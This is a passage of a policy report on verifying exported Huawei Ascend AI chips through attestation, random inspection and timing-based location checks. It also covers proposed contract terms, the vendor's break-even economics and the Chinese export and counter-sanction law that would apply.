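The buyer may reasonably want to leave its intelligence machines out entirely. The partner will then know nothing about them, and the contract should list them as unverified so that nobody assumes they passed.

### A worked example with 2,008 chips

The verifiers can request a signed attestation from each of the 2,008 chips every day with almost no effort. Physical checks are slower, and are meant to catch fraud that signature checks miss.

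Suppose again that 20 chips are missing or substituted. An inspector arrives with the list of serial numbers, lets a computer pick 300 at random and asks to see those chips. She leaves 1,708 unexamined, so the chance that the first bad chip is among them is 1,708/2,008. For the second it is 1,707/2,007, and so on down to 1,689/1,989 for the twentieth. All 20 escape only if each is outside the sample:

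(1,708/2,008) × (1,707/2,007) × … × (1,689/1,989) ≈ 0.039

The inspector therefore has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. To reach 99 percent, she would have to examine roughly 410 chips.

| Bad chips in the order | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 96% |

Repeated visits help detect small numbers of missing chips. If the same five chips stay missing and the inspector draws a new sample each quarter, four visits give about a 96 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

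These figures hold only if she picks individual chips. Picking whole servers would mean opening fewer of them, since each gives access to all its chips, but it could more easily miss bad chips that sit together. If the order came in 251 servers of eight chips each, 38 servers would contain 304 chips, slightly more than the original sample. But if the 20 bad chips were all in three servers, she would have only a 39 percent chance of picking at least one of those servers. She should either sample chip by chip or open more servers.

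Surprise matters as much as sample size, for the reasons Rehman gives against regular audits. The inspector should draw the serial numbers after she arrives and give staff little time to fetch a chip from elsewhere. For each selected chip, she should disconnect the server from the network and send it a fresh challenge from her own laptop. If another machine had been answering for the chip, she will get no answer.

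Timing a chip's signed reply to a challenge limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Signals in fibre travel 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the challenger. The nearest Chinese territory is about 4,000 km from Cairo, so a chip there would need at least 40 milliseconds to answer a challenger in Cairo, and one in Beijing would need about 75.

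There is little reason to worry about Ascend chips ending up in China, where Huawei sells them freely, but that is the main worry for any Nvidia chips on the same site. An American partner might care more about Iran, whose border is about 1,400 km from Cairo, or Russia, which is more than 1,600 km away. The 10-millisecond limit, which places the chip within 1,000 km of Cairo, excludes both. It does not show that the chip is in Egypt, because Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and part of Saudi Arabia are also within that radius. A one-millisecond limit would narrow the radius to 100 km.

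A signal sent by radio or through newer hollow fibre travels faster, at close to 300 km per millisecond, which would extend the radius to 1,500 km. That would still exclude China by a wide margin but would include a strip of western Iran.

The challenger has to be near the chips. A challenger in Frankfurt, about 2,900 km from Cairo in a straight line, could not get a reply from there in under 29 milliseconds, and real cables take longer routes. If the reply took 50 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, a radius that nearly reaches western China. The US partner must also know where the challenger is. A buyer that controlled the machine could move it along with the chips, so the partner might place it in an American cloud company's local office or an embassy.

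The chip's signing time also counts towards the 10 milliseconds, and the small security processor inside an AI chip may need longer than that to produce a signature. Subtracting an estimate of the signing time is risky, since each millisecond of error adds 100 km to the radius. A better method is distance bounding, in which the verifier times how long the chip takes to return a quick calculation based on a secret they share, and the chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards. Huawei may have to write new firmware for this, so the contract should require it explicitly.

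### When a check fails

Most failures will come from compliant chips. If a compliant chip failed one daily check in a thousand, 2,008 chips would produce about two failures a day and more than 700 a year. A contract that treated each one as suspected smuggling would soon become unworkable.

Certificates also expire. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle Secure Boot Failures Caused by Certificate Changes?* describes a case in its server operating system, where one of two certificates expired in April 2025 and servers that trusted only that one could fail secure boot. The same mistake with Ascend firmware could make every chip in the order fail at once. That would suggest an administrative error, whereas a few chips that stop responding one after another would be more worrying.

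| Failure | What the daily check shows | How to detect or confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied keys | Nothing unusual | The same identity answers from two places, or an inspector finds no chip behind it |
| Answers relayed from a distant chip | Valid signature, late reply | Repeat the timing test |
| Answers relayed from a chip nearby | Nothing unusual | The chip stops answering when an inspector isolates the server |
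| Firmware update not yet on the approved list | Many chips report the same unknown hash | Compare it with Huawei's latest release |
| Expired certificate | All affected chips fail together | Read the dates on the certificate |
| Physical attack that extracts a key | Possibly nothing | Broken seals, laboratory examination or a duplicate identity |
| Chip switched off or removed | No reply | Visit the site |

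Physical attacks are the hardest to rule out, because the buyer has the chips in its own building and can work on them for years. Making tampering visible is more realistic than making it impossible. In draft rule text for American chips, Burga asks that circumvention require significant time or money in proportion to the number of chips. For an Ascend order, every chip should therefore have its own key, so that breaking into one chip does not expose the other 2,007.

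The response to a failed test should escalate. The operator repeats the test within a day and restarts the chip if necessary. If the chip still fails after three days, the buyer tells the partner and opens the server. After two weeks without an explanation, the partner can demand an unannounced inspection of the whole site. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, has a similar rule for American chips. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would report this to BIS after a reasonable time to check or repair it.

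Contractual penalties are safer than the automatic shutdown that some people will want for chips that fail their checks. A government that runs hospital or tax software on the machines will not accept automatic shutdown, and whoever controlled that function in a Huawei chip could use it as a weapon. Under a contract, the buyer can withhold money from Huawei if the attestation feature does not work, and the partner can restrict the buyer's future American supplies if chips disappear.

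### Terms for the contract

The contract should limit the performance loss from the security feature, or operators will find reasons to switch it off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that Nvidia's B200 chips lost about 1 to 3 percent of their performance when running finished models in protected mode on well-configured systems, and 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Huawei claims a loss of less than 1 percent for a separate method that disguises users' data, and around 5 percent if it also disguises the model. Most of the loss comes from protecting data during the computation, so a daily signed report should slow the chips far less. A limit of 5 percent seems fair for the protected mode, and the contract should specify the test used to measure it.

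The terms below follow from the choices above. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Demonstration before award.** Each bidder lends one server of the offered model to an independent laboratory, which confirms that it can check the chips' reports without the bidder's help.
2. **Keys.** Each chip generates a private key that never leaves it. On delivery, the buyer certifies the public key in front of the partner's observer. The supplier's certificate remains as a second proof.
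3. **Reports.** Each chip answers a fresh challenge with a signed SPDM report of its identity, firmware hashes and security settings. The supplier states the longest time the chip takes to sign.
4. **Firmware.** The supplier gives the laboratory the source code and hash of the boot and security firmware 30 days before each release. The operator installs only approved versions, except for urgent fixes, which get two weeks' provisional approval.
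5. **Verification.** The buyer and the partner run separate verifiers. The supplier provides everything they need to work without a connection to its servers.
6. **Data.** The partner receives the signed reports and response times. It receives no user data, model or record of how busy the chips are.
7. **Location.** Every chip answers a timed challenge at least once a month from a machine whose position the partner has confirmed. For a site in Cairo, the limit is 10 milliseconds.
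8. **Inspection.** Inspectors may examine 300 randomly chosen chips up to four times a year without notice. The laboratory may destroy ten, and the supplier replaces them at no charge.
9. **Incidents.** The supplier tells the buyer and the laboratory within three days if it learns that someone has copied a key or bypassed a check.
10. **Control.** No firmware allows the supplier to disable, slow or locate a chip without the buyer's consent.
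11. **Payment.** The buyer holds back 15 percent of the price until the whole order has passed its checks for 90 days. If the supplier cannot make the feature work within six months, the buyer may return the chips for a refund.

The demonstration is the term to insist on first. It requires one server and some engineers' time, and if Huawei refused, the buyer would learn early that the features in the white paper are not ready for outsiders. The refund would be the hardest term to win, especially for a buyer receiving Chinese loans or scarce chips. A larger retained payment might work instead.

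## Are export orders large enough to be worth the vendor's trouble?

Export orders are probably too small to make an attestation feature worthwhile for Huawei as long as Chinese buyers will take every chip it makes. Huawei's offer to Egypt, the best-documented foreign bid, was for 2,008 chips. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, about 80 times as many, in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

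### Huawei's output and demand at home

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* recounts a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Egypt's order would be about 0.3 percent of that. Newer estimates are higher and cover more of the product line, so Egypt's share is smaller still. In March, two people told Reuters (2026) that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of the newer 950PR in 2026. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei.

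Huawei may miss the 950PR target. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists in the autumn that few 950PRs had reached the market. He said systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, with large-scale supply due around the turn of the year. Xu added that Ascend production fell far short of Chinese demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full push abroad. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), summarising The Register, reports that he also acknowledged deliveries to a limited number of foreign customers. Their names and the size of their orders are not public.

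Xu also said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China on the sales Huawei could count, but gave no market share. That was not true in 2025, when Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese AI chip market, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, a fifth of the total, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

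The claim is plausible for 2026. Nvidia's licensed shipments of its H200 chip to China brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $900 million. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips for the year, an average of $3 billion a quarter, up from $7.5 billion, according to Wu's Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. The comparison leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

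The American data-centre rule of November 2026 will probably further increase demand within China for Chinese chips. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, and the rule now restricts that supply. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, was already running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

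Memory is the other bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Washington tightened controls on selling it to China in December 2024, and Chinese vendors have since bought more of it on the grey market, typically at several times the price that buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei says it designed the memory in the 950 series itself but has not explained who makes it or where. In late November it was preparing to release details of a new memory chip that could outperform those of Samsung and SK Hynix, according to The Star's *Huawei teases next-gen AI memory chip to take on Samsung, Hynix* (2026). If Huawei can make that chip in volume, memory will no longer limit Ascend production, but SMIC's capacity still would.

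New models will not necessarily free older ones for export. Huawei has moved the 960DT, the training version of its next chip, forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It is now due in the first quarter of 2027, followed by the 960PR in the third quarter and the 970 in 2028. Yet the older 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and its price had risen since January, although a chip of its age would normally be getting cheaper. The fast schedule also means that a feature built only for the 950 would have about a year before that chip's successor arrived, so Huawei would want to reuse the work on later chips.

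### When the feature pays for itself

A vendor that cares only about profit should add attestation if the extra profit from sales that depend on it exceeds the cost of developing it plus the added cost of each chip. The number of chips it must sell to break even is

chips needed = fixed cost ÷ (extra profit per chip − added cost per chip)

An export order counts toward the value of attestation only if the vendor would lose the order without it. If Egypt would buy the same chips without attestation, the feature earns Huawei nothing there, however many chips Egypt orders.

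The extra profit from each exported chip depends on whether the vendor has chips to spare. If it does, the export is an additional sale and the vendor earns its full margin on it. If every chip already has a domestic buyer, the export replaces a domestic sale and the vendor gains only the difference between the export and domestic prices.

Suppose the feature costs $50 million to develop and $100 per chip, and foreign buyers pay $2,000 more per chip than Chinese ones. When supply is short, each export replaces a domestic sale, so Huawei gains $1,900 per chip and must export about 26,300 to break even, or roughly 13 orders the size of Egypt's. With spare capacity, exports are additional sales. If the margin is $8,000, Huawei gains $7,900 per chip and must export about 6,300, or just over three such orders.

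These are illustrative numbers, and Huawei has published neither its development costs nor its margins. The home prices are better documented. In September 2026, Reuters reported the following prices per card, converted here at the exchange rate in its article:

- The 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,300.
- The 910C cost more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year.
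- The 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan, or about $11,900, up from about 60,000.

A $2,000 premium would therefore add about 5 percent to the price of a 950DT and 17 percent to the price of a 950PR. The $8,000 margin looks reasonable for a 950DT, at about a fifth of its price. For a 950PR it would be two-thirds of the price, which is hard to believe given what Chinese vendors pay for memory.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Except in the last row, supply is short.

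| Assumption | Chips needed | Orders of Egypt's size |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $50 million fixed, $100 per chip, $2,000 premium | 26,300 | 13 |
| Added cost of $200 per chip | 27,800 | 14 |
| Fixed cost of $10 million | 5,300 | 2.6 |
| Fixed cost of $100 million | 52,600 | 26 |
| Premium of $1,000 | 55,600 | 28 |
| Premium of 10 percent on a 950PR | 45,800 | 23 |
| Premium of 10 percent on a 950DT | 13,800 | 7 |
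| Premium of $100 or less | No number is enough | None |
| Spare capacity and an $8,000 margin | 6,300 | 3.2 |

The number of chips Huawei must export to break even depends most on the export premium. Doubling the cost per chip barely changes that number, and changing the fixed cost changes it in proportion. But as the premium falls towards $100, the number grows without limit. Below $100, Huawei loses money on every chip it diverts from a Chinese customer, so a larger order increases the loss.

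Foreign buyers probably don't pay any premium. Nobody has published an export price for an Ascend chip, but Semafor reported that Huawei offered Malaysia steep discounts. Prices in China are also rising quickly. Reuters reported that the 950DT's price rose 20 to 50 percent in two months, and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times put Huawei's recent increase at 60 percent. Even a 20 percent rise is about $6,200 a card, three times the assumed premium. If Huawei had agreed to a fixed export price in July, it could have lost the whole premium by September. A buyer could remove this risk by offering the Chinese price at delivery plus a fixed amount for attestation, though few finance ministries would like an open-ended price.

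Spare capacity could appear sooner if Beijing let in more American chips. It had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, as many chips as Huawei's original 910C target for the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, such shipments stall because Beijing reportedly wants Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their overseas operations, while Washington requires the licensed chips to stay in China. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, so Huawei is unlikely to face much competition from it soon.

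### Why Huawei might accept a loss

Huawei could easily afford the feature. A $50 million project would equal about 0.4 percent of its expected AI chip revenue for 2026. In 2025 the company announced plans to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years on open-source computing and on attracting developers to its products. It could treat attestation as another such expense, without needing any single order to repay it.

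Huawei's behaviour suggests that it already values foreign orders for more than their immediate profit. It bid in Egypt while it had too few chips for its Chinese customers. According to Adeli, the contract would be the first known export of its most advanced Ascend processors. Huawei could then show other governments a working national system. It is also leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad.

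At a $2,000 premium, the Egyptian order would contribute about $3.8 million towards the $50 million, so Huawei would have to believe that having a first attested site as a reference was worth another $46 million in later business. That is possible for a company of its size, but only business that depends on attestation would count. A successful data centre in Cairo without the feature would be nearly as good an advertisement to a government that did not need to satisfy a US partner.

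Development may also cost much less than $50 million. Huawei already advertises a built-in root of trust and signed reports for Ascend, so the remaining work would be mostly on buyer-held keys, outside verifiers and laboratory access to the firmware. If that work cost $10 million, Huawei could recover it by selling 5,300 chips. Suppose a buyer ordered 2,000 now and promised 8,000 more if the feature worked, and Huawei gave the second order an even chance. Its expected sales would be 6,000 chips, just enough to cover its costs. A memorandum of understanding would be a weaker incentive because Huawei would think the later order less likely.

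Huawei would also face costs beyond engineering, most importantly the risk that inspections help Washington find its suppliers. If losing a supplier cost Huawei $1 billion in profit, each percentage point added to the chance of that loss would cost it $10 million on average, as much as the whole development budget in the cheaper case. Limiting what inspectors see would therefore save Huawei more than a discount on laboratory fees.

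### Orders from several buyers

When several buyers ask for the same feature, they share the development cost. If Egypt paid the whole $50 million, each chip would cost it about $24,900 more, or two-thirds of the home price of a 950DT. Five buyers with orders of the same size would each pay about $5,000 more per chip, or 13 percent. With 13 buyers, the increase would be about $1,900, or 5 percent.

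A direct payment toward the development cost would suit Huawei better than a promised premium, because Huawei would receive the money even if a buyer later cut its order. The buyers could make the payment depend on a successful demonstration. When supply is short, they would still have to match the price Huawei gets in China for every chip, because sharing the development cost cannot make sales worthwhile if Huawei loses money on each chip.

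Together, Malaysia and Egypt might come close to the lower thresholds. At the September price of a 910C, Malaysia's $494 million AI budget would buy about 30,000 chips if the government spent nothing on buildings, servers, networks or staff. If a third went on chips, it would buy about 10,000. Adding Egypt's 2,008 would bring the total to less than half of what Huawei needs in the starting case but nearly twice what it needs with spare capacity. However, the two governments are choosing suppliers at different times, and either could still pick Nvidia.

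The buyers would have to agree on one report format, one procedure for adding keys and one laboratory, because Huawei would have to repeat much of the work if each government demanded its own version. The buyers would also need to stop members from waiting for others to pay. One solution is for the founding buyers to own the right to use the verifier software and charge later customers a share of the original cost. Another is for each government to announce that it will refuse chips without the feature after a certain date, which gives Huawei a reason to start before it has 13 signed contracts. Governments that had already negotiated discounts or Chinese loans might not want to risk them by joining.

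### Competition from American chips

American competition limits how much Huawei can charge for attestation. Nvidia's current chips already have it, so a buyer that can get them has little reason to pay extra for it on a slower Ascend. Nvidia can also supply far more computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia chips planned for the United Arab Emirates equalled half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. McGuire, who supports American export controls, concluded that Chinese vendors could not supply large data centres both at home and overseas.

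Competition can also make attestation more valuable, since Huawei might have to offer it to stay in a tender where Nvidia does. This would matter most for a buyer that has a licence for some American chips and wants a second supplier. If Washington refused to license any chips, the buyer might pay Huawei a higher price, but it would have less need to prove anything to an American partner. The same buyer is therefore unlikely to both pay a large premium and have a strong need for attestation.

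A buyer could also choose Nvidia after Huawei had developed the feature, so Huawei would be sensible to ask for a deposit before starting.

### Smaller vendors

A foreign order would matter more to a smaller company, but it would also have to divert a larger share of its output to recover the same costs. The table uses IDC's figures for shipments in China in 2025. The figures for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar are calculated from IDC's rounded percentages.

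| Vendor | Shipments in China, 2025 | Egypt's 2,008 chips as a share | 26,300 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 0.2% | 3% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 0.8% | 10% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 1.7% | 23% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 1.7% | 23% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2.4% | 32% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 3% | 40% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 4% | 53% |

An order from Cairo would matter to Iluvatar, but the company would have to export more than half its 2025 volume to break even in the starting case. Breaking even would be harder with cheaper chips, because a $2,000 premium would be a larger share of the price. A smaller company could do better if it already had most of the hardware. Hygon's experience with attested server processors might help, though its AI accelerators would still need separate work.

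These companies are also short of chips. Reuters reported that Iluvatar had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to 100,000 chips and had given it chips meant for Iluvatar's own use. MetaX, Iluvatar and Cambricon have all raised their prices. Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry* says that Chinese authorities reportedly coordinate access to advanced manufacturing, with Huawei first in line, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, the server maker Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX. A vendor far down the list might want a foreign order but be unable to get the chips made.

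None of the vendors is known to depend on exports, and IDC's figures cover only sales in China. T-Head and Kunlunxin have the least need for foreign buyers because their parent companies use many of their chips. Moore Threads, MetaX, Iluvatar, Biren and Enflame have no comparable parent and would probably be the first to look abroad if demand in China weakened. Until then, a foreign buyer is most likely to interest them by paying the development cost in advance and accepting delivery in 2028 or later.

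## Would Beijing allow it, and would chips sold in China get it too?

Beijing would probably let Huawei sell chips that report to their buyers, but not chips that must report to Washington. Chinese customers would get much the same chips without the outside checks, so even if attestation succeeded on exported chips, it would verify almost none of the computing inside China.

### What Beijing objected to in the H20

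On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit within US export limits. Washington had lifted a ban on selling it to China about two weeks earlier. The CAC pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions on exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts' view that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors.

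The CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), contains no technical finding about the H20. The regulator based its case on what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia could build. The relevant fines for a company are capped at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, so a formal security review was the larger danger. Micron, an American memory maker, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of buying them.

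After the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). Telecom and cloud companies were still buying cautiously in December (Caixin Global, 2025). By the time Washington cleared the better H200, Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). The security complaint therefore also suited industrial policy, and outsiders cannot tell how sincere it was.

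Later events gave Chinese officials more reason to worry about tracking. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia's location software was optional when Washington cleared the H200, but within a year Nvidia's monitoring service was compulsory for companies renting out its chips abroad.

Beijing's newest statements are about American rules and don't discuss chip features. On 17 November 2026 the foreign ministry called the new US chip rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day. No Chinese authority is known to have said whether a Chinese chip may report to a foreign verifier.

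The H20 case gives a buyer one useful argument. The CAC required a foreign vendor to explain its chip's hidden risks and submit evidence. Malaysia could claim the same right if it asked Huawei to prove that Ascend chips on Malaysian territory run only approved firmware.

### The Chinese laws that would apply

China's Ministry of Commerce lists civilian goods with military uses that need an export licence. Item 5A002 covers chips with cryptographic functions if their keys exceed a minimum length, which all modern keys do, and they can encrypt at least 10 gigabits of data or produce at least 50,000 signatures per second. An AI chip's security processor probably signs far too slowly to reach the second limit.

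Confidential computing is more likely to need a licence. The link between a server's main processor and an accelerator can carry about 500 gigabits per second in each direction, so if a chip encrypts this traffic at full speed, its encryption speed is about fifty times the limit. Huawei could argue that an accelerator is not a "security chip", the term the list uses. A buyer that needs only signed reports can avoid this question by specifying confidential computing as a separate option in its order.

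The list also covers server products that manage keys for 10,000 or more objects. A Huawei key server for Egypt's 2,008 chips would fall below that threshold, but one for a Malaysian order of 10,000 would meet it. A buyer that ran its own certificate authority on non-Chinese software would not need Huawei's key server.

According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, an applicant for an export licence must explain the encryption and identify the end user and purpose, and the commerce ministry then decides with the State Cryptography Administration. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Encryption including export licensing requirements* notes that rules from 2023 exempt encryption in everyday goods, but a data-centre accelerator hardly fits that description.

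Beijing may already control exports of the whole system. The same list includes equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers, if each link carries more than 2 gigabytes per second, with exceptions for ordinary network hardware. Huawei's cluster connections might be covered, in which case officials could refuse an export without mentioning attestation.

Giving a foreign laboratory the source code of security firmware could count as exporting technology. China keeps a list of technologies whose export is banned and a longer list of those whose export is restricted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the December 2023 lists, notes that they do not explain how officials review restricted technologies. A buyer should make Huawei responsible for resolving this before it awards the contract. Having the laboratory read the code at a supervised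 site in China might reduce the problem, but would make the laboratory less independent.

**Foreign jurisdiction.** Two State Council decrees of April 2026 are the most serious obstacle. Decree 835 lets the government list and punish those who "promote or participate in implementing" foreign measures that China considers improper. It also refers to criminal liability for individuals, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Improper measures include those that violate international law and harm Chinese interests, including those of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Beijing would certainly count the American guidance on Ascend chips as such a measure. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that anyone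 who helped carry out the guidance might break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

If BIS authorised a Malaysian site on condition that its Ascend chips sent reports to an American verifier, Huawei would be building a tool to enforce the rule under which its own chips are presumed illegal. The Malaysian operator could also be exposed under Decree 835, which can reach conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China, a term it does not define.

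Decree 834 restricts foreign organisations from collecting information about supply chains inside China. This makes it risky for an outside laboratory to watch Huawei load keys at a Chinese factory, and even riskier to ask which plant made the silicon. Buyer-held keys avoid most of this risk because the buyer adds them in its own country.

Enforcement has increased. Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions to China's Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. A lawsuit under the anti-sanctions law ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, and the commerce ministry has issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But officials still have room to approve a contract they like, because Decree 835 allows exemptions and, as of April, the ministries had published no detailed guidance on the two decrees, according to Morgan Lewis.

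Data law is the smallest obstacle. The CAC based the H20 summons on laws that protect networks and users in China, whereas an attestation report from a chip in Cairo would contain a serial number and some firmware hashes but no Chinese personal data.

### Buyer control and foreign control

Whether Beijing consents would depend largely on who can demand a report and what happens afterwards. If an Egyptian ministry runs the verifier, Huawei can present attestation as an ordinary security product. China's 2019 baseline cybersecurity standard already recommends checking a computer's boot software against a root of trust and, for more important systems, sending the result to the operator's own security centre. An Ascend chip that reported to an Egyptian security centre would extend this practice abroad and perhaps win users for Chinese standards.

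Beijing would find it harder to accept an independent American verifier, even if the buyer's contract allowed one, because reports can reveal more than a chip's condition. If Huawei numbered its chips in sequence, an American analyst could compare two deliveries six months apart and work out roughly how many it had made in between. Firmware versions would show which sites had not yet fixed a known flaw. To limit these leaks, Huawei could use random identifiers and the verifier could receive the reports a few weeks late, although the delay would make location checks less useful.

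If Huawei sold a chip that a foreign government could locate at will or switch off, the chip would be open to the same complaint Beijing made about Nvidia's H20. Beijing would also have to explain why it allowed Huawei to build what it had condemned.

Beijing wants Huawei to win customers abroad, and refusing a buyer's security requirement would give Nvidia an easy argument against Huawei. There looks to be about a three in four chance that Beijing would tolerate a feature that the buyer controls and whose results the buyer is free to share. The chance is probably below one in five if the contract requires an independent American verifier, and there is almost no chance that Beijing would accept a reporting duty under US law. A buyer that wants Chinese consent should therefore base the requirement on its own security policy. However, Washington would have less reason to trust a buyer-controlled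 feature than either of the other two arrangements.

### How one market's rules spread

A rule in one market can change products sold elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter car emission limits than the rest of the United States, and car makers met them to keep selling there. In 1990 Congress brought national limits close to California's. Vogel also found that German car makers, which already had to meet American standards, supported strict limits in Europe. A company that has paid to comply with a rule gains if its rivals must pay too.

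In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford describes a similar process in which companies often apply EU rules worldwide, although no other government requires them to. She argues that this needs five conditions. AI accelerators meet few of them.

The first is **market size**. Companies obey the EU because they depend on its customers, but Huawei could easily do without Egypt's. Huawei cannot do without the Chinese market, so Chinese requirements are more likely to shape the chips it sells abroad than foreign requirements are to shape those it sells at home.

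Regulatory capacity means having the staff and legal power to enforce a rule. Malaysia's trade ministry already struggles to track Nvidia chips, and evaluating Huawei's firmware is much harder.

Bradford's third condition is strict rules. No government is known to require chips to prove their state to anyone other than the maker and the buyer. Unlike a law, a clause in a tender binds only one supplier for one delivery and doesn't cover later sales.

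Accelerators meet the fourth condition, **targets that cannot move**, better than they meet the others. EU consumer rules apply wherever the maker is based because the consumers stay in Europe. Similarly, if a government must keep its population database at home, Huawei cannot escape that government's terms by serving it from another country. Cloud customers are more mobile and can rent from a region with weaker terms.

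The last condition is that **products cannot be split**, meaning that one version for everyone costs less than two. Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C charging worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because making two hardware versions would have been expensive. When another EU law forced it to admit rival app stores in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, because it could split the product cheaply in software. Attestation involves both hardware and software, so chips sold in China would get only the hardware part.

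Vogel's mechanism could still operate inside China. If Huawei had paid to develop attestation, it might ask Beijing to make the feature a national standard, which would burden smaller rivals such as Iluvatar. That would put working attestation in many more chips, but the attestation reports would go to Chinese operators or authorities, and foreign verifiers would not see them.

### Which parts of a chip a vendor can split

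Nvidia has shown that a vendor can easily adapt one design for two markets. After the American export controls of October 2022, it sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. A vendor can likewise offer a security feature in one market and not the other, and can make that separation at several levels.

| Part | How the export version would differ | Cost of a second version | Can the vendor reverse it later? |
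|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | It carries the buyer's certificate as well as Huawei's | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Firmware | It answers outside challenges, while the Chinese build ignores them | Testing and maintaining two versions | Yes, with an update |
| Fuse | The vendor permanently burns a tiny link that turns a function on or off | Almost nothing | No |
| Silicon | It contains circuits that the Chinese chip lacks | Often $10 million or more for new masks, plus months of testing | No |

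A separate export design would need its own masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print a chip's circuits. If a set cost $15 million, it would add almost $7,500 to each of Egypt's 2,008 chips. Huawei would therefore keep one design and put the root of trust, the key storage and any circuit for fast location checks in every chip. It already advertises a root of trust for Ascend, so much of that hardware is probably already in Chinese data centres.

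Chips sold in China would probably have the attestation function but with outside reporting switched off. If Huawei did this only by using different firmware in China, it could later turn reporting on with an update, though an inspector would still have to enrol a new key in each chip. If Huawei had instead blown a fuse to disable the function, neither the update nor the enrolment would work.

A buyer who wants attestation to spread to chips sold in China could ask Huawei to make the split in firmware instead of with a fuse. But the buyer would gain nothing directly from that term, and Beijing might prefer the fuse because nobody can reverse it.

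### Solar panels as a test

The solar panel trade shows how exporters respond when one large customer demands proof that other customers don't require. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a US law enacted in December 2021 and enforced since June 2022, presumes that goods with any content from China's Xinjiang region were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Xinjiang had recently produced about 45 percent of the world's polysilicon, the purified silicon used in most panels.

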